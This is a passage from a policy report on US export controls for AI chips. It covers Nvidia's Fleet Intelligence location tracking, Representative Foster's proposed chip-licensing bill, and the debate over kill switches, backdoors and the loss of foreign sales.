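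On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's Senate testimony, Nvidia said it would require "neocloud" providers (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software's new purpose would be to verify the identity and location of chips for BIS audits. Nvidia would also continue to visit customers after delivery. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* describes the requirement as covering only some overseas providers.

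Nvidia did not say when the requirement would begin, according to Voltgrid News. It also disclosed no penalties for providers that refused, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Stopping sales to such a provider would be a strong penalty, but it would not affect a shell company that already had its chips and did not intend to buy more.

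The software's ability to detect a move depends on how it determines location, which neither of Nvidia's two technical announcements explains. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the software uses server readings and communication delays. If the service timed how long a signed reply from the chip took to arrive, an owner could not easily make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Malaysia. If the service relied on the server's internet address instead, the owner could disguise the location by sending traffic through a computer in Malaysia. A signature alone would not prevent this, because the chip produces a valid one wherever it is.

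Nvidia says the service already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, about as many as in one cluster for training the most capable models. The figure is also of little use for judging smuggling, since these chips belong to customers who installed the software before Nvidia announced the requirement. Better measures would be the share of exported chips that report regularly and how quickly Nvidia investigates those that stop.

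Huang cited Fleet Intelligence at the Senate hearing as part of his response to smuggling. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of earlier misleading the public by claiming Nvidia tracked every chip. Huang said in his opening statement that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). The day before, Nvidia's general counsel had testified to two House committees behind closed doors. Representative Brian Mast, who chairs one of them, said afterwards that the company had probably had controls suited to a maker of video game chips.

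The software could still make legitimate exports easier. Richard Rudometkin, a vice president of the Illinois server company International Computer Concepts, told Martin that he would promise to install Fleet Intelligence if it helped his Malaysian customers get approval for chips. He worried more about the November export rule, which added another round of checks for customers who had already passed his company's own.

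### Foster's plan for chips that check a licence

Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, told Reuters in May 2025 that he would propose rules to check that chips were where their export licences allowed. He also planned to propose rules to stop chips from starting up if they were not properly licensed under export controls. The Chip Security Act, which he co-sponsored later that month, included only the location checks.

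Foster returned to the second in November 2026. According to Infobae, he plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced processors, and each chip would have to verify its licence before going online. He had not published the bill's text, so it was unclear who would sign the licences, how long they would last, or whether the rule would apply to chips inside the United States.

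A licence requirement would close the largest gap in the Act, which is that a smuggler can disconnect a tracked chip and keep using it where nobody can find it. Under Foster's plan, a disconnected chip would stop working once it needed a new licence. A licence requirement would also need much stronger security than a location check, because a smuggler who defeated it could use the chip without restriction. Defeating a location check only hides the smuggling, which investigators may still discover through an informant or a missing shipment.

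The licence issuer could also combine the two measures by requiring a recent location check before each renewal. A chip that stopped responding to location checks would then eventually stop running, but a fault in the landmark network could interrupt lawful work.

Foster's party is due to control the House from January 2027, and Hakeem Jeffries, who supports keeping the Chip Security Act in the defence bill, is expected to become Speaker. That improves the chance that Foster's bill will get a hearing. However, the Chip Security Act won broad support partly because it would not disable chips, so some of its sponsors may not support a licence requirement.

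### Backdoors, kill switches and lost sales

In 2025 Chinese authorities questioned Nvidia about the security of its chips, apparently in response to the proposed tracking law, according to Transformer. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors (hidden ways around a device's normal protections) or kill switches (ways to disable it remotely), and argued that adding them would be a mistake. When it announced its monitoring service in December 2025, Nvidia told Wccftech and other outlets that neither it nor a remote actor could disable its chips.

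Nvidia objects to tracking as well as kill switches because it thinks both threaten foreign customers' trust. Buyers may be unable to tell whether a reporting feature does only what its maker promises. If enough of them chose Huawei chips instead, the United States would lose sales and some influence over how those buyers used AI.

Other critics worry about security and privacy. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law argues that location features could create new weaknesses in the chips and endanger the systems that use them. In Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, an executive of the technology trade group ITI objects that one version of the Act mentioned "workload verification methods". He argues that even suggesting companies might have to report their customers' computing tasks to the US government would add to foreign distrust.

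The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Act, replies that the Act "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. The clause it quotes is narrower. Under it, nothing in the Act may be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside an approved area.) This prevents BIS from using the Act to demand a kill switch, but as worded it does not prohibit a company from adding one.

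Supporters have a stronger case when they say that a delay check doesn't need a backdoor. The chip has to sign a random number, and its reply gives the landmark server its identity and approximate distance. The reply doesn't include the customer's data or give the landmark server control over the chip. A badly written program for sending these replies could still give an attacker a way into the customer's server. Keeping the program small and open-source would reduce that risk, and Nvidia has published the code of the program that Fleet Intelligence installs on customers' servers.

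IAPS adds that a check can be useful even if a determined smuggler can evade it, because evasion costs money. That standard is reasonable for the Act, which, unlike RAND's proposed exchange, would not allow new exports.

The likely loss of sales is hard to estimate. Transformer reported in 2025 that Huawei's products remained far behind American ones in quality and scale, which limited buyers' alternatives. Buyers in Malaysia and Singapore also need a US export licence under the November 2026 rule, whether or not the chips report their location. Some may prefer a tracked chip to a long wait or a refusal, as Rudometkin's response suggests. But a customer planning a data centre to last ten years may care more about future American rules than present ones.

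Foster's plan gives that customer a stronger reason to worry. A government that knows where a chip is can complain, investigate or refuse further sales, but one that controls the chip's licences can also stop it from running. A Malaysian company would need American permission both to buy its chips and to keep using them. Sharing the signing key among several governments would limit this power, but the United States would have to give up sole control of a tool designed to enforce its own export rules.

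Opponents also fear that tracking will lead to stronger controls. The original Act would have required annual reviews of further mechanisms, and Foster, one of its main sponsors, has already announced a licensing bill. Congress could reassure foreign buyers by prohibiting remote shutdown outright, but that would rule out Foster's proposal.
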